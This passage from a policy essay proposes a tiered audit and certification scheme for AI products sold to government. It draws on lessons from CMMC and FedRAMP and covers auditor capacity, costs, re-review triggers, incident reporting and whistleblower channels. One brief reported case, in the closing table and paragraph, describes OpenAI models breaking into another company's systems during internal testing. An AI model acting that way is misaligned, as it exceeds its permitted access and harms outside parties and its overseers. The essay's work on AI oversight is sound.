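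The result depends heavily on officials not putting every product in the top tier. If agencies insisted on the high-risk audit for all 300 products, the scheme would need 282 auditors and the backlog would return. Something like this happened under CMMC, when prime contractors demanded Level 2 from subcontractors that didn't need it. An agency that asks for a higher tier than the rules require should therefore have to pay the difference in cost.

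Even with no queue, a full audit that began on release day would take ten weeks, and these developers release a new version about every nine weeks. Auditors would have to start while the developer was still training the model, so they would need continuing access to the company.

The auditors in this example would also depend heavily on individual developers. If four firms split the work equally, each developer would account for about 24 percent of one firm's hours, well above the usual 10 or 15 percent threshold. A central fund would pay the firm even if it criticized the developer.

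The middle of Brundage and colleagues' cost range for a lowest-level audit is $450,000. If that covers 2,000 hours, the rate is $225 an hour and the whole tiered scheme would cost about $23 million a year. Schoemaker reports that the government awarded $3.3 billion in AI contracts in 2022, so a 0.7 percent levy on those contracts would have covered the scheme's annual cost.

For the 12-person company, a medium-risk audit would cost $45,000 instead of $450,000. A high-risk audit would cost $180,000, still more than the Defense Department expected a small contractor to spend on a CMMC assessment. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market. If the levy were a percentage of sales, large vendors would pay for most small firms' audits. They would probably complain about subsidizing their competitors, but many of those competitors also pay to use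 their models.

### Starting when there are enough auditors

The Defense Department set dates for CMMC before it knew whether there would be enough assessors. An AI scheme could instead begin each tier's requirement six months after the office shows that accredited auditors can handle 120 percent of the expected demand.

In the example, the office could begin with major versions and high-risk products once it had 67 auditors. It should measure capacity by counting the audits teams have finished, because a list of people with credentials can greatly overstate how much work they can do. Brundage and colleagues want public reports on auditing capacity at least quarterly. They also warn that asking for more audits than the field can supply encourages auditors to cut corners.

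People may not train as auditors until they know there will be work, and they may be especially wary after what happened to CMMC's assessors. The government could solve this by paying for a fixed number of audits from the first year, starting with the models its employees already use. No rule would require these audits yet, but the government would learn something useful about its own tools.

Vendors that dislike audits might also try to keep the requirement from taking effect, for instance by hiring away the auditors. The law should therefore set a deadline after which government testers would audit the riskiest models themselves if there were still too few private auditors. The Commerce Department's testing center isn't ready to do that. According to Brundage and colleagues, its British counterpart has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while the American center has substantially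 less.

ProPublica's second lesson is that an oversight program is only as effective as its resources allow. FedRAMP says it now operates "with an absolute minimum of support staff". Funding the certification office from the levy would protect it from sudden budget cuts, but the office might then hesitate to refuse vendors whose sales pay its salaries. Congress could reduce that temptation by setting the office's budget for several years at a time and returning any surplus.

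### Keeping a certificate accurate

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check things as often as they change, which might mean once or twice a year for a company's management and continuously for a product's settings. The office could avoid much of the argument over which changes matter by listing the events that trigger a new review:

- The developer changes the model's weights.
- The product gains a new tool or permission, such as the ability to send email.
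- Someone removes or loosens a safeguard.
- The vendor moves customers to a different version.
- The failure rate on a fixed set of automatic tests rises above the certified figure.

The automatic tests are meant to catch changes that nobody thought to list. Regular retesting is already practical. Desai describes a new commercial service that combines a standard security audit with quarterly tests of AI agents. FedRAMP lets vendors decide how significant their own changes are, but in this scheme the auditor should decide, using the vendor's full record of changes. Agencies can also look for unannounced model switches themselves with tools such as stampr-AI, which checks whether the model behind a service has changed.

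This rule could slow improvements, including urgent security fixes. A vendor should be able to install such a fix immediately and have the auditor review it within ten days. Vendors might also save up small changes for one large release, which would be harder to review. In the worked example, treating every minor version as a major one would use 93 percent of the auditors' time and leave them almost no spare time for a busy month.

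Some problems will appear only in use. Defense contracts already require suppliers to report cyber incidents, and Schoemaker recommends the same for AI. The contract would have to define an incident carefully, because a model can cause harm while working as intended, with no attacker involved. Reports are especially valuable for AI because many products share the same models, and one company's report can warn the rest. But companies will hide incidents if reporting them puts their certificates at risk. Companies that report promptly should therefore face only a review, and should lose their certificates if they conceal an incident.

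Employees are the most likely to know when a company is hiding something, as the fraud cases against defense contractors showed. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for employees to report concealment and, at the highest level of auditing, rewards for exposing computing that a company has not accounted for. The auditors' own staff should have a channel too. FedRAMP had one, but agencies never saw what assessors confided through it. The office should investigate each concern and publish what it confirms, without naming the source. A false report from a disgruntled employee could still cause weeks of needless work, so investigators would need to be able to close weak cases quickly.

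An executive at the developer would sign specific, testable statements about a named version. The lead auditor would sign the findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues. Auditors' liability needs a limit, though, because they have far less money than the developers they audit and might refuse to examine the riskiest models if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. The law could protect auditors who followed the standards and leave those who falsified findings fully liable.

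### CSET's advice, two years later

Schoemaker published the CSET paper in May 2024, before FedRAMP approved GCC High and before CMMC's third-party phase collapsed. The paper uses cybersecurity purchasing rules as a model for AI and makes five recommendations, which later events have tested.

| Recommendation | What has happened since | The case for it now |
|---|---|---|
| Sort AI systems into categories of risk | Prime contractors demanded CMMC Level 2 from firms that didn't need it | Stronger, if officials can stop buyers from overclassifying |
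| Audit only the riskier systems | The Defense Department suspended outside assessments over cost and a shortage of assessors | Stronger, but not enough alone |
| Train purchasing staff before the rules start | The department acknowledged that it had marked sensitive information inconsistently | Stronger |
| Use private auditors, but let the government make the final decision | FedRAMP made the final decision on GCC High and approved it without the evidence | Weaker |
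| Require incident reports through contracts | OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during internal tests | Stronger |

Auditing by risk did not resolve CMMC's shortage of assessors. Schoemaker notes that a revision of the program cut the number of suppliers needing an outside assessment by almost two-thirds, from 221,286 to 78,085, but this was still far more than the available assessors could handle. The paper also contains good evidence against the self-assessments that remain. In a 2022 survey of 300 defense suppliers, 70 percent claimed to comply on the basis of a self-assessment, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements.

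Schoemaker also expected AI audits to be manageable because each would cover a single product, not a whole company's practices. That scope now looks too narrow, as OpenAI's accident during internal testing showed. Frontier developers need broader audits, though product audits are still right for the 12-person company.

The paper presents FedRAMP as a success for private auditing, largely because the government kept the final decision. Leaving that decision with the government is still better than CMMC's arrangement, in which a private firm grants the certificate, because Congress and the public can hold an official responsible. But Schoemaker assumed that officials with the power to refuse a product would feel free to do so, and with GCC High they did not.
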